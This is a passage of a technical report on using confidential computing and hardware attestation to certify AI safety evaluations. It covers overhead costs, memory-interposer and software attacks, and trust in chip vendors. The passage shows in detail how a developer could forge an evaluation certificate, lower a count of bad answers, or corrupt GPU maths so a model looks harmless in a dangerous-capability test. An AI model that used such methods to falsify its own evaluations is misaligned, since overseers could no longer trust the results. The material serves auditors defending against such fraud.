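| Eager mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| Eager mode with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

Eager mode alone accounts for nearly all of the increase, so copying the activations can't be the main cause. Reading activations is slow even without confidential computing, where the model took 3.5 times as long with the hooks as with recorded commands. Confidential mode added another 0.6 seconds to the run with hooks, about twelve times what it added to the run with recorded commands.

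An auditor with Blackwell GPUs can't rely on the 33% figure. In the Blackwell study, a 9-billion-parameter model in eager mode fell from 246 to 127 tokens per second, so the same output took almost twice as long. GLM-5.1 might do better, since the study used a much smaller model on a single GPU, but nobody has published a figure for GLM-5.1 on Blackwell.

Better tools could avoid much of this slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers with hooks in eager mode and recording the rest, which would help an auditor who wants activations from a few layers. It might also be possible to write the hooks as GPU operations, so the engine could record them along with the model. Either change would speed up the test in ordinary mode too.

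### The "under 5%" figure

Trask and colleagues took the figure of less than 5% for the Gemini trial from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, which predates every benchmark above.

Wang and colleagues probably ran the closest published check, because they used the same type of Google Cloud machine, with one H100 and Intel TDX. Their two models lost 15.0% and 17.5%, so the hardware alone doesn't guarantee a loss of only 5%. These results don't rule out the 5% figure for Gemini, because Google's own software for running it may handle confidential mode better or worse than the engine in that test.

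In its trial, Pour Demain measured an overhead of 6.7% even for ordinary serving. Losses were below 5% in some other tests, including large-batch runs on the H100 in the 2024 study and ten of NVIDIA's 14 results. An evaluator could reasonably aim for 5% with a tuned engine and full batches, but should confirm it in a trial run before budgeting for it.

### What 100 GPU-hours would cost

Suppose an evaluation takes 100 GPU-hours in ordinary mode, on a server with eight H200s. The price of a GPU-hour varies a lot. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* gives a speed of 572 tokens per second per GPU and a cost of $0.59 per million tokens, which implies

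$$\frac{572 \times 3{,}600}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$0.59 \approx \$1.20 \text{ per GPU-hour}$$

That is the price for a large cloud company. An auditor who rents one server for a day or two would probably pay more, so the table also uses a price of $3.

| | Ordinary mode | 7% extra time | 33% extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 100 | 107 | 133 |
| Time on eight GPUs | 12.5 hours | 13.4 hours | 16.6 hours |
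| Cost at $1.20 | $120 | $128 | $160 |
| Cost at $3 | $300 | $321 | $399 |

At $3 per GPU-hour, confidential mode adds $21 to a plain evaluation and $99 to one with hooks. The $99 assumes that the 100 hours already include the slowdown from eager mode. If the evaluation would take 100 hours with recorded commands, and the unnamed model's 3.5-fold slowdown applied here too, the hooks would raise it to about 350 GPU-hours, or $1,050. Confidential mode would raise that to about 470 GPU-hours, or $1,410.

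These sums leave out hashing the model, checking the attestation reports and starting the CVM. The Blackwell study didn't measure attestation or start-up either. For a model of ordinary size, these steps should take minutes, so they matter mainly for short tests.

Staff time is likely to cost more than confidential mode. Writing, reviewing and approving the code took most of the 28-minute call in the 2024 pilot. If a real evaluation needed one engineer from each side for a full day, at an assumed $100 an hour each, the review would cost $1,600, about 76 times the $21 for confidential mode.

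In very large evaluations, the extra running time can cost more than the code review, because reviewing the code takes about as long for 500 prompts as for 500,000. If confidential mode adds 7% to the running time, the added cost would match the $1,600 review at about 7,600 GPU-hours. If it adds 33%, the costs would match at about 1,600 GPU-hours. An auditor planning to read activations on that scale would save more by fixing the hooks than by speeding up the approvals.

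## Physical attacks that forge attestation

An evaluation certificate is worthless if the developer can sign one without running the test. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) showed this is possible by recovering a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine. They also ran GPU work outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 and included parts from second-hand marketplaces.

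The researchers, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, disclosed the attack on 28 October 2025. It requires opening the server and controlling its operating system, both of which a developer can already do when it tests a model on its own servers.

### Attacks on server memory

A server's main memory sits in modules that plug into the motherboard. The processor encrypts a CVM's data before sending it to these modules. Someone who opens the server can tamper with a module or insert an interposer, a small device between the module and its slot. Researchers have disclosed five such attacks since late 2024.

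| Attack | Disclosed | Cost | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | About $10 | Integrity: attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | Mainly confidentiality: data in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Under $1,000 | Both: an Intel SGX signing key, then forged reports |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Both on Intel SGX and TDX; confidentiality on AMD SEV-SNP |
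| DDRop | September 2026 | Low, with no published figure | Integrity: data in Intel and AMD machines, and TDX attestation |

All five experiments attacked the CPU's memory, not the H100's own memory, which sits in the same package as the GPU, where an interposer can't easily reach it.

Attacks on the memory bus predate those in the table. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues worked out a protected program's access patterns by watching which memory addresses it used. This leaked secrets but did not forge attestation. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, which made these attacks easy to dismiss.

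BadRAM uses a memory module that misreports its size, so two addresses lead to the same place in memory. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) broke SEV-SNP's attestation this way after a single period of access to the module. Intel and AMD machines now check for such overlaps at start-up. Battering RAM creates the overlaps with an interposer, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that such devices evade the check. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks, says the team extracted sensitive information from protected servers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* acknowledges a possible loss of integrity. According to SecurityWeek, no software or firmware update can fix the problem.

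WireTap shows that a breach of confidentiality can quickly become a breach of integrity. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers recovered an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes and used it to forge a report. They then joined the test network of the Secret Network blockchain and received a secret seed meant only for genuine TEEs. An evaluator could expose its test questions in the same way if a forged report led it to encrypt them for a TEE that doesn't exist.

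Battering RAM and WireTap worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, as *TEE.fail* (2025) points out. Anyone running an H100 with Intel TDX on a newer server with DDR5 memory could still assume they were unaffected. Within a month, *TEE.fail* showed an attack that works on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and on Xeon 6.

### Equal data, equal ciphertext

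WireTap and TEE.fail don't break the encryption itself. They exploit the fact that server memory encryption is deterministic. The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and for each block

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

where $C$ is the ciphertext, $K$ is a key inside the processor, $a$ is the block's address and $P$ is the data. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times.

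Suppose a harness marks each answer by writing "bad" or "acceptable" to the same memory block, which holds nothing else. An observer on the memory connection sees only two different ciphertexts. Once the observer learns which ciphertext stands for which mark, perhaps from a question with an obvious answer, they can read the rest of the marks without the key.

This works only when the data has few possible values. A block of random data has $2^{128}$ possibilities, far too many to list. An attestation key is random too, but a processor signing with it handles the key in small pieces, each with few possible values. Chuang and colleagues recovered the key from a single signing operation by recognising repeated ciphertexts.

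Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs didn't have this weakness, because its encryption also used a value that changed with every write. That protection was hard to scale, and Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The change made these attacks possible, but it also made confidential AI practical, since a large model's weights would not have fit in 512 MB.

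### The key that TEE.fail took

On Intel machines, TEE.fail extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which certifies the attestation key that signs reports. Press reports generally say, less precisely, that it stole attestation keys. A small Intel program on each server holds the PCK, and Intel issues a certificate for the key. Both SGX and TDX rely on this arrangement.

With a PCK, Chuang and colleagues could create their own attestation keys and certify them. The PCK came from a machine that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", so even a verifier that required the latest security updates would have accepted the forged attestations. The researchers did not obtain Intel's root key or the keys of any other machine. A stolen PCK therefore lets a forger impersonate only the server it came from, although the forger can do so from any computer.

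On AMD, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from ordinary encryption software running inside a CVM on a Zen 5 processor, the newest SEV-SNP platform at the time, but they don't report extracting AMD's attestation key. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, which helps explain why forging reports was possible on Intel.

An evaluation on AMD hardware could still be at risk if its software keeps its own signing key. CACTEE's controller, for example, signs certificates with a key tied to its attestation. An attacker who copied that key from memory could sign false certificates without needing the processor's attestation key. The worked example with the four-character digests avoids this weakness because the processor signs a hash of the certificate directly.

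Better protection for Intel's own signing programs wouldn't solve the whole problem either. Chuang and colleagues also took a key from a Secret Network enclave without using the PCK, and obtained the network's master key.

### Why the GPU's report still passed

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, without breaking an NVIDIA key or forging a GPU report. The attestation passed because everything in it was true of the other computer's GPU.

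The attack forged the CPU's report, which is used to verify the software that checks the GPU. A forged report can contain the correct measurements for that software even if no confidential VM (CVM) is running it. Checking the CPU and GPU reports together doesn't reveal the forgery, because both signatures are valid.

The researchers demonstrated this on a programming notebook host and a chat interface for a language model, both built with Dstack, the framework for confidential containers. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. An evaluation harness would be much like these applications.

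### A certificate for a run that never took place

A stolen key is so damaging because the verifier never sees the machine and cannot tell from a report's signature whether the hardware took the measurements or a forger made them up.

The worked example used the illustrative digests 7c1e for the model, b204 for the harness and 5fa9 for the data. A developer with a stolen key can forge a result without asking the model any questions. It records two bad answers out of 500, or 0.4%, in a result file. It then puts the file's hash and the three agreed digests in a certificate, copies the published reference values into a CPU report, and signs the report.

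| Check | Honest run | Forged report |
|---|---|---|
| Signature leads to Intel | Passes | Passes |
| CVM's measurements match | Passes | Passes, because the reference values are public |
| Model, harness and data digests match | Passes | Passes, because the parties agreed them in advance |
| Nonce is fresh | Passes | Passes, because the forger signs after receiving it |
| GPU's report is valid | Passes | Passes, with a report from a real GPU elsewhere |

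If an auditor demands the full set of answers, the forger has to produce 500 plausible ones, but a more cautious model could write them. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this either, because the evaluator would send them to the forged TEE. The auditor would be more likely to notice the forgery if it later asked the public model similar questions and got many more bad answers.

An attacker could reuse the stolen PCK to certify other models, or many runs with small, convincing differences between their scores. If the theft were discovered, the auditor could not tell from the signatures which certificates were forged, so the machine's genuine results would become doubtful too.

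### Old data that passes for new

A newer attack, DDRop, can interfere with a run that really takes place. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed it in September 2026 in *DDRop*. The attack makes some writes to DDR5 memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data. The old data still decrypts properly, and the processor can't tell that it is out of date because the encryption doesn't show when it was written.

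On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to put a CVM into debug mode and forge attestation reports. On AMD SEV-SNP, they could interfere with protected machines. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attacker needs control of the server as well as the interposer, which again fits a developer running the server on its own premises.

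Lost writes could in principle change an evaluation's score without a stolen key. If the harness raised its count of bad answers from ten to eleven and that write disappeared, it might carry on from ten. The model, harness and signature would all be genuine, but the certified number would be wrong. De Meulemeester and colleagues didn't try this. Dropping exactly the right write in a large evaluation may be difficult, and forging the whole report looks easier.

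### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD don't dispute that TEE.fail works. Intel's announcement says the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" for physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

Intel has since set out the limits in more detail. Its technical paper on memory protection, published in November 2025 and revised in April 2026, lists what a machine's two memory modes protect against. The cryptographic mode stores a short check value with each piece of data, to reveal changes. For an attacker with physical access, Intel (2026) gives these answers:

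| Protection against | Logical integrity mode | Cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | Partial | Partial |
| Changing the data | No | Partial |
| Replaying old data | No | No |

The protection against reading holds only if the attacker sees each ciphertext once, for example after stealing a memory module. An attacker with an interposer sees ciphertexts repeatedly. Programmers can add fresh random values to sensitive data at every write, but Intel notes that this takes extra storage. Doing this for all of a large model's memory would be impractical.

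A lasting fix needs new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in current processors. De Meulemeester and Wilke list stronger cryptography and memory built into the processor's package as the two thorough fixes. They say Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned the first, and that the second limits the amount of memory. Sakurai, writing in September 2026, thinks waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic. The defences that appeared in 2026 address who controls the machine instead.

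The chip makers published their exclusion of physical attacks before these attacks, and it is fair to customers of a well-guarded cloud. But Chuang and colleagues conclude that users of TEEs "must ensure they trust their cloud". If the developer runs the cloud, users must therefore trust the company being tested.

The earlier reason for ignoring physical attacks on the GPU, that they are difficult and likely to destroy the chip, doesn't apply to the CPU's memory, because an interposer doesn't require opening a chip. The $1,000 cost is also trivial beside the price of an eight-GPU server. The larger obstacle for a developer is that several employees might have to take part in an obvious fraud and keep quiet about it. Publishing the best of twenty honest runs is much easier and much less likely to end in court, so most developers tempted to improve a score would probably do that instead.

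Attestation is supposed to spare outsiders from guessing how honest a developer is. A certificate from a server in the developer's sole custody is good evidence that neither mistakes nor outside hackers corrupted the evaluation, but it shouldn't count as proof that the developer didn't tamper with it.

### Somebody else's building

The most direct remedy is to run the evaluation on a machine that the developer can't physically access. An independent data centre could host the machine, and the developer would send its encrypted weights there. The developer would then need the host's help to forge a certificate, and the host has little to gain from a better safety score.

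Moving the machine also shifts the confidentiality risk, because the new host could use an interposer to try to extract the weights or the test questions. A developer might reasonably value its weights more than any certificate. A locked cage in the developer's data centre, with the auditor holding the keys and watching the cameras, might be easier to accept. The auditor would have to guard it continuously, because DDRop's interposer takes only minutes to install.

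The auditor also has to know that the report came from the guarded machine. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, explains that a report covers the CPU model, its microcode and what it launched, but not the CPU's location, so a server in a basement can produce the same report as one in a reputable data centre. In June 2025, months before TEE.fail, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* suggested using each CPU's unique identifier to close this gap. Several schemes now attempt something similar.

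| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | Works only on SEV-SNP, and in practice only for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner, or somebody acting for the owner | Works only on SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud company, through a separate security chip or a virtual one | Adds another component to trust |
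| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registering a machine is slow and costly |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The verifier has to trust that organisation's physical security |

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposed Data Center Execution Assurance shortly before TEE.fail became public. The table's account of the rival schemes draws mainly on Sakurai, who designed TEE Anchor and works for a confidential-computing company, so it may favour TEE Anchor somewhat. The basic idea is that an organisation signs a certificate for a CPU's identifier, and the verifier checks that the same identifier appears in the attestation evidence. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

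This check also limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the identifier of the machine it came from. An auditor who accepts only the identifier of a server in an independent data centre will reject a forgery signed with a key taken from a server in the developer's office.

None of these schemes helps if the developer vouches for its own machine. Sakurai's threat model assumes that attackers can't physically reach the endorsing organisation's servers, so in an evaluation that organisation would have to be the independent host or the auditor. Intel's scheme allows the signer of an endorsement to differ from the owner of the machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) leaves the verifier to decide whether that is acceptable, so an auditor should check both names.

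### Keys stolen earlier

Physically securing a server now doesn't help if its attestation keys were already stolen. In the Intel forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a user named Elod asked what to do about CPUs that might have been attacked months or years before installation, such as second-hand ones, and whether inspecting the machine and then sealing it would be enough. The thread has no replies.

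An inspection alone wouldn't be enough, because copying a key leaves no trace on the server. Bronk and colleagues' draft from July 2026 recommends a factory reset when a machine changes hands, which partly solves this problem. The reset gives the machine a new identifier and makes endorsements of the old one useless. If the independent host resets the server on arrival and endorses only the new identifier, a verifier who requires that endorsement should reject reports signed with a previously stolen PCK. The reset has to come after the developer loses physical access, or the developer could steal the new key.

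The chip maker can revoke a leaked key's certificate, but somebody first has to learn of the leak, and a developer who copied a key from its own server has no reason to report it. Sakurai warns that the chip maker may take time to act even after a report. TEE Anchor therefore lets the endorsing organisation immediately withdraw its own certificate for a machine.

Intel provides no built-in way to revoke an individual ownership endorsement, so an old one can stay valid until it expires. Intel's tool sets the lifetime to five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues advise keeping it short. Five years is far too long for a safety evaluation. A host could reset the machine before each test and issue an endorsement that lasts only a few days, leaving a thief very little time to use a stolen key.

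## Software flaws and side channels in the host and the GPU

A guarded server is safe from interposers, but its administrator, or an intruder who takes over the host, could still attack the confidential virtual machine (CVM) through software. Intel and AMD take responsibility for patching against most software attacks, but not physical ones, so an auditor also has to know which patches a machine had when it signed a certificate.

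Some of these flaws could change or forge a result. Others only expose weights or prompts.

### Traffic between the CPU and the H100

Data passes between the CVM and the GPU through shared memory that the host can read and alter. Gu and colleagues traced six routes through this memory on an H100 in confidential-computing mode.

| Route | What a hostile host could do | Could it falsify a result? |
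|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | See message headers; reorder, repeat or drop some commands | Possibly, but nobody has shown it |
| Small memory transfers | Tell large transfers from small ones by their timing | No |
| Reports of memory faults | See when a new fault occurs | No |
| Set-up of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Redirect the GPU to other commands, though the GPU checks their signatures | Unlikely |
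| Wiping of freed memory | See the commands and fake the signal that wiping has finished | Unlikely |
| CUDA | Unknown | Unknown |

The driver encrypts its commands but not the queue's metadata, which includes the pointers to the next message. Gu and colleagues read this metadata from the host. They argue that a host could also change the pointers to make the GPU process some calls out of order, twice or not at all, but they don't report trying it. These calls manage the GPU and don't carry out the model's arithmetic, so a missing call seems more likely to crash the run than to turn a bad answer into a refusal.

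The timing test covered 4,394 transfers over the life of a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, which were hard to tell apart. The timings reveal something about the GPU's activity but very little about the evaluation questions.

CUDA matters most to an evaluation because it moves the weights and prompts and starts the programs that run the model. Gu and colleagues saw it fetch encryption keys, but its code is closed, so they could only reason about what it ought to protect. They found no flaw in it but couldn't rule one out. They explain that the GPU's copy engines use a counter to reject old encrypted data, which should stop a host from replaying an earlier prompt.

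Running a model across several H100s creates another weakness, because these GPUs don't encrypt the traffic between them. Someone who could intercept that traffic might read or change the model's intermediate values. Gu and colleagues used one GPU at a time, so they didn't test this.

### GPU attacks outside confidential mode

Three studies attacked other NVIDIA GPUs using only software. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) corrupted a GPU's memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured small delays to learn what another user was running.

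| Attack | Hardware tested | Confidential mode | Attacker's position | Could it falsify a result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000, a workstation card | Not available on this card | A program on the same GPU | Yes, on this hardware |
| PAGE404 | GH200, an Arm CPU joined to a Hopper GPU | Almost certainly off | Another partition of the same GPU | No |
| Timing channel | RTX 6000 Ada, RTX PRO 5000 and 6000 Blackwell | Almost certainly off | Another GPU in the same server | Not directly |

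The word "almost" applies to the last two because their attacks crossed boundaries between ordinary containers or users, in set-ups without CVMs. None of the three breaks the H100 in confidential mode.

GPUBreach uses Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Lin and colleagues used the attack to gain access to other programs' GPU memory and copy a language model's weights. They also changed one instruction in an NVIDIA maths library, which cut some models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. A model sabotaged this way would look harmless in a test of dangerous abilities, and its hash would still match because its weights wouldn't have changed.

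The A6000 had error-correcting memory switched off. It also uses a different kind of memory from the H100, and Lin and colleagues know of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with the H100's kind. They add that, according to NVIDIA's security notice, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. In confidential mode, the attacking program would also have to run inside the CVM. A developer could include such a program in its inference code, but would have easier ways to cheat.

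In PAGE404, a spy could identify which language model was running with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate a prompt's length to within 4.6 tokens on average. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse. That seems fair for an evaluation, because a question's length reveals little about its content.

The timing channel is more worrying, since it can reveal whether a model refused a request. Song and colleagues timed reads from the server's main memory, which slow down while a model on another GPU is sending data there. Refusals are often short, so a short burst of traffic suggests a refusal. Their best balanced accuracy was 95.5%.

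If the errors are equally common in both directions and every answer that isn't a refusal is bad, a spy would count about 32 apparent bad answers over 500 prompts when the true number is 10, and about 50 when it is 30. Chance would typically move either count by about five. A developer could tell a run heading for 2% bad answers from one heading for 6%, and stop the second, but it couldn't reliably pick out the luckier of two runs of the same model. The leak would still undo part of the protection that the Gemini trial got from keeping the answers secret.

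However, the attack works only when a model constantly moves data to the CPU's memory, and the full procedure failed on about a third of fresh runs. A common production set-up with bursty traffic leaked nothing measurable. Keeping other jobs off the server would remove the spy, but only if someone other than the developer controls the server.

### Software attacks on the CVM

The CVM contains the harness and the GPU's driver, so Gu and colleagues conclude that breaking the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection. Several attacks have broken the guarantee in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, that the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) "cannot silently corrupt guest state".

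Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues found in *CacheWarp* that a host could undo some of a CVM's writes to memory, so that the CVM's programs carried on with old values. In principle, a host could use this to lower a count of bad answers, as it might with DDRop, but without an interposer. *AMD CacheWarp Vulnerability Afflicts Previous Gen EPYC Server CPUs, Patch Issued*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the flaw affects the first three generations of AMD's EPYC server processors and that AMD patched only the third. The third generation was the first with SEV-SNP, so no evaluation should be running on the two unpatched generations.

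Some of the same researchers later found a way to shift a CVM's stack pointer, which keeps a program's place in its working memory. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) used this to recover a private key, bypass a login password and gain administrator rights inside the CVM. AMD released patches in July 2025 and rated the flaw's severity as low, according to SecurityWeek. The flaw is extremely serious for an evaluation, though, because an administrator could rewrite the scoring function in memory after the CVM had been measured.

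*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that lets the host read and change a CVM's memory and obtain false attestation reports. The attack alters the motherboard's start-up firmware, which SEV-SNP treats as untrusted. The altered firmware misdirects some of the AMD security processor's writes while the processor sets up memory protection. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, Google has already applied a fix to its AMD CVMs. A developer's own server needs a separate update.

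Intel's TDX had a similar problem with live migration, which moves a running CVM to another machine. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard et al., 2024) reports that a host could export a CVM it controlled, replace its measurements with those of an honest CVM, and import it again. Intel's software would then produce a report that contained the false measurements and passed verification. Intel fixed this in version 1.5.05 of the TDX module.

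Google then reviewed live migration with Intel in 2025 and found five vulnerabilities (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, 2026). According to SecurityWeek, one of them let a host make a migratable CVM debuggable. Intel (2026) rated the set as high severity and released firmware updates in February 2026. TDX reports include a field showing whether a CVM can migrate. Evaluations rarely need to move between machines partway through, so an auditor should reject any CVM that can migrate. The auditor should also require the patched versions, because the 2024 flaw let a host falsify that field.

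Hosts can also spy on a CVM without changing anything. On some AMD processors, the host can read a CVM's encrypted memory and look for repeated ciphertexts, much as an interposer does. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes this leak and similar ones through performance counters and power readings, and notes that AMD's recent processors can hide the ciphertext. These leaks threaten the evaluation result only if the stolen secret is a key that signs certificates.

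### How a patch shows up in a report

AMD's attestation reports include version numbers for the security processor's firmware and the CPU's microcode, and the verifier can set a minimum for each. In the case of StackWarp, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives the lowest safe microcode values, in hexadecimal:

| Fourth-generation EPYC | Minimum microcode value |
|---|---|
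| Genoa | 56 |
| Genoa-X | 51 |
| Bergamo | 1B |

A report from a Genoa machine with a value of 55 would have a valid signature, but an auditor should reject it. AMD added these values on 27 February 2026, six weeks after it first published the bulletin.

Some fixes also require changes to attestation. When Google researchers found a way to load malicious microcode, AMD had to update the security firmware on some machines as well, so that a CVM could verify that the fix was in place.

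A minimum version is useful only if a machine with old firmware can't claim to have new firmware. AMD prevents this by giving each version a different signing key. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret $K_{255}$ and hashes it repeatedly:

$$K_{v-1} = H(K_v)$$

Firmware version $v$ receives only the secret $K_v$. Someone who breaks into version 7 can calculate the secrets for versions 6 and below, but can't reverse the hash to get the secret for version 8.

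*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* shows how to bypass this on Milan, the third generation of EPYC. The researchers installed old firmware, exploited a known flaw in it and extracted the root secret, all through software. With that secret, they could calculate the key for any version, including ones AMD hasn't released. They reported this last step to AMD in April 2026, and AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed.

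That reply doesn't help an auditor, because Milan's permanent boot code has no rollback protection and the developer can reinstall the old firmware at any time. Once someone has the root secret, no update can restore trust in that chip's attestation reports. An auditor should probably refuse Milan processors. The two later generations have an extra check that blocks the firmware exploit used in the first step.

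On Intel machines, the attestation report's measurement of the TDX module shows whether the module is a patched release. NVIDIA's reference values also cover old releases, so the auditor should also set minimum versions for the GPU's driver and VBIOS.

### Certificates from before the patch

A certificate's signature stays valid after researchers find a flaw in the machine that produced it. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025. The public learned of it in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. In November 2025, an auditor who required every published update could still have accepted a report from a vulnerable machine.

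If a newly found flaw only leaks data, earlier scores remain valid, though the evaluator may need to retire the test questions. If the flaw could change or forge results, how much to doubt earlier scores depends mainly on who controlled the host during the run. A certificate from an independent data centre would still be fairly good evidence, but one from the developer's own server would be much weaker.

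Auditors can prepare for new flaws by keeping the complete CPU and GPU reports with each certificate, not just a note that they passed. When a flaw appears, they can search the reports for affected versions and flag the corresponding certificates.

A date before the flaw became public isn't enough reason to accept a certificate, because the hardware's reports contain no trusted date. A developer who stole an AMD secret today could sign for older firmware versions too, and so could forge a certificate and claim that it was a year old. The auditor who sent the nonce would know when the run took place, but other readers wouldn't. Entering each certificate in a public log as soon as the run ends would give everyone a date they could check.

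If a result is important, the auditor can repeat the test on a patched machine, which would cost about $321 in the earlier example of 100 GPU-hours. The developer must have kept the old weights, and the evaluator needs test questions that haven't leaked. A new score within the agreed margin would restore confidence in the old one, while a much worse score would be a good reason to withdraw the certificate.

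## How much trust falls on hardware vendors and cloud providers

Patches, guarded buildings and public logs help protect an evaluation from the developer and from hackers, but they wouldn't expose a false report that the chip maker had signed, because every check relies on the maker's signature.

### Who could fake what

| Party | What it controls | What it could fake |
|---|---|---|
| CPU maker (Intel or AMD) | The CPU's keys, certificates and firmware | The whole CPU report, including the score |
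| NVIDIA | Device keys and their certificates | A GPU report |
| NVIDIA | Firmware signing | Altered calculations on a GPU that passes every check |
| NVIDIA | Reference values | A match for firmware that a verifier should reject |
| NVIDIA | Revocation service | A clean record for a leaked key, or a revocation that blocks an honest GPU |
| NVIDIA | Verification service | A "pass" for a report that fails |
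| Cloud provider | The building, the host software and sometimes a verification service | A "pass" for an ordinary machine, if it runs the verification service |
| Author of the guest system | The operating system and start-up software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) | The hashes and score that go into the CPU's report |

The CPU maker could forge a complete certificate without help from NVIDIA or the cloud provider. The score is bound to the CPU's report, and anyone can rent an H100 to get a genuine GPU report to go with it.

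NVIDIA would find it harder to falsify a score. A forged GPU report doesn't change the hashes on the CPU side, so NVIDIA would need firmware that changes the model's answers during the test without making the answers look odd. A test of dangerous abilities would be easier to falsify, because corrupting a few calculations could be enough, as in the GPUBreach attack.

The guest system's author could do as much damage as the CPU maker, but an auditor can read the source code and, if the build is reproducible, rebuild the image.

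A cloud provider that only rents out machines would have to extract a key or get help from a chip maker. Many providers do more. Amazon designs the Nitro hardware in its own cloud, and Google filled several roles in the Gemini trial. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists guarantees customers need from the provider, including that the hardware's private key hasn't leaked and that the measurements are correct. The paper acknowledges that outsiders can have trouble checking a provider's limits on staff access, and cites a third-party review of Amazon's system. A reader of the certificate who relies on such a review would also have to trust the reviewer.

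Even an honest vendor can make mistakes that compromise attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the ÆPIC Leak, in which a processor failed to clear part of a private register. An attacker could use this flaw to extract secrets and forge attestations with software alone.

### What a verifier can check alone

| Check | Can the verifier do it locally? | What it still takes from the vendor |
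|---|---|---|
| The nonce is fresh | Yes | Nothing |
| The signatures lead to the vendor's root certificate | Yes | The root certificate, obtained in advance |
| The GPU's measurements match | Yes | Signed reference values from NVIDIA's server |
| No certificate has been revoked | No | A current answer from NVIDIA's server |
| The CVM's image matches its source code | Yes, if the build is reproducible | Nothing |
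| The signing key exists only inside a genuine chip | No | The vendor's word |
| The closed firmware behaves as described | No | The vendor's word |

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the company's local verifier still contacts NVIDIA's servers for reference values and revocation status. Intel says the local GPU verifier in its own service also contacts them for this data, so adding Intel's service doesn't remove the dependence on NVIDIA.

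NVIDIA labels its remote attestation service "Most Secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. That may be good advice for a customer who trusts NVIDIA and worries about setting up the checks incorrectly. An auditor who doubts NVIDIA should run the checks locally and keep the signed reference values. Two auditors could then compare their saved copies and prove it if NVIDIA had given one of them special values.

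### Keys from outside the chip

Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or who can certify a new one, can produce valid reports for any measurements without having the chip. An employee of the CPU maker with access to its certifying key could create a key pair on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a genuine processor, and then forge a certificate as a thief with a stolen key could, but without touching a server.

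NVIDIA could certify a key that was never in a chip, so its promise to destroy its copies of the fused keys doesn't solve this. The CPU makers may not need a new key. Sakurai writes that the maker of a TEE knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. The maker could therefore imitate the exact machine an auditor had approved.

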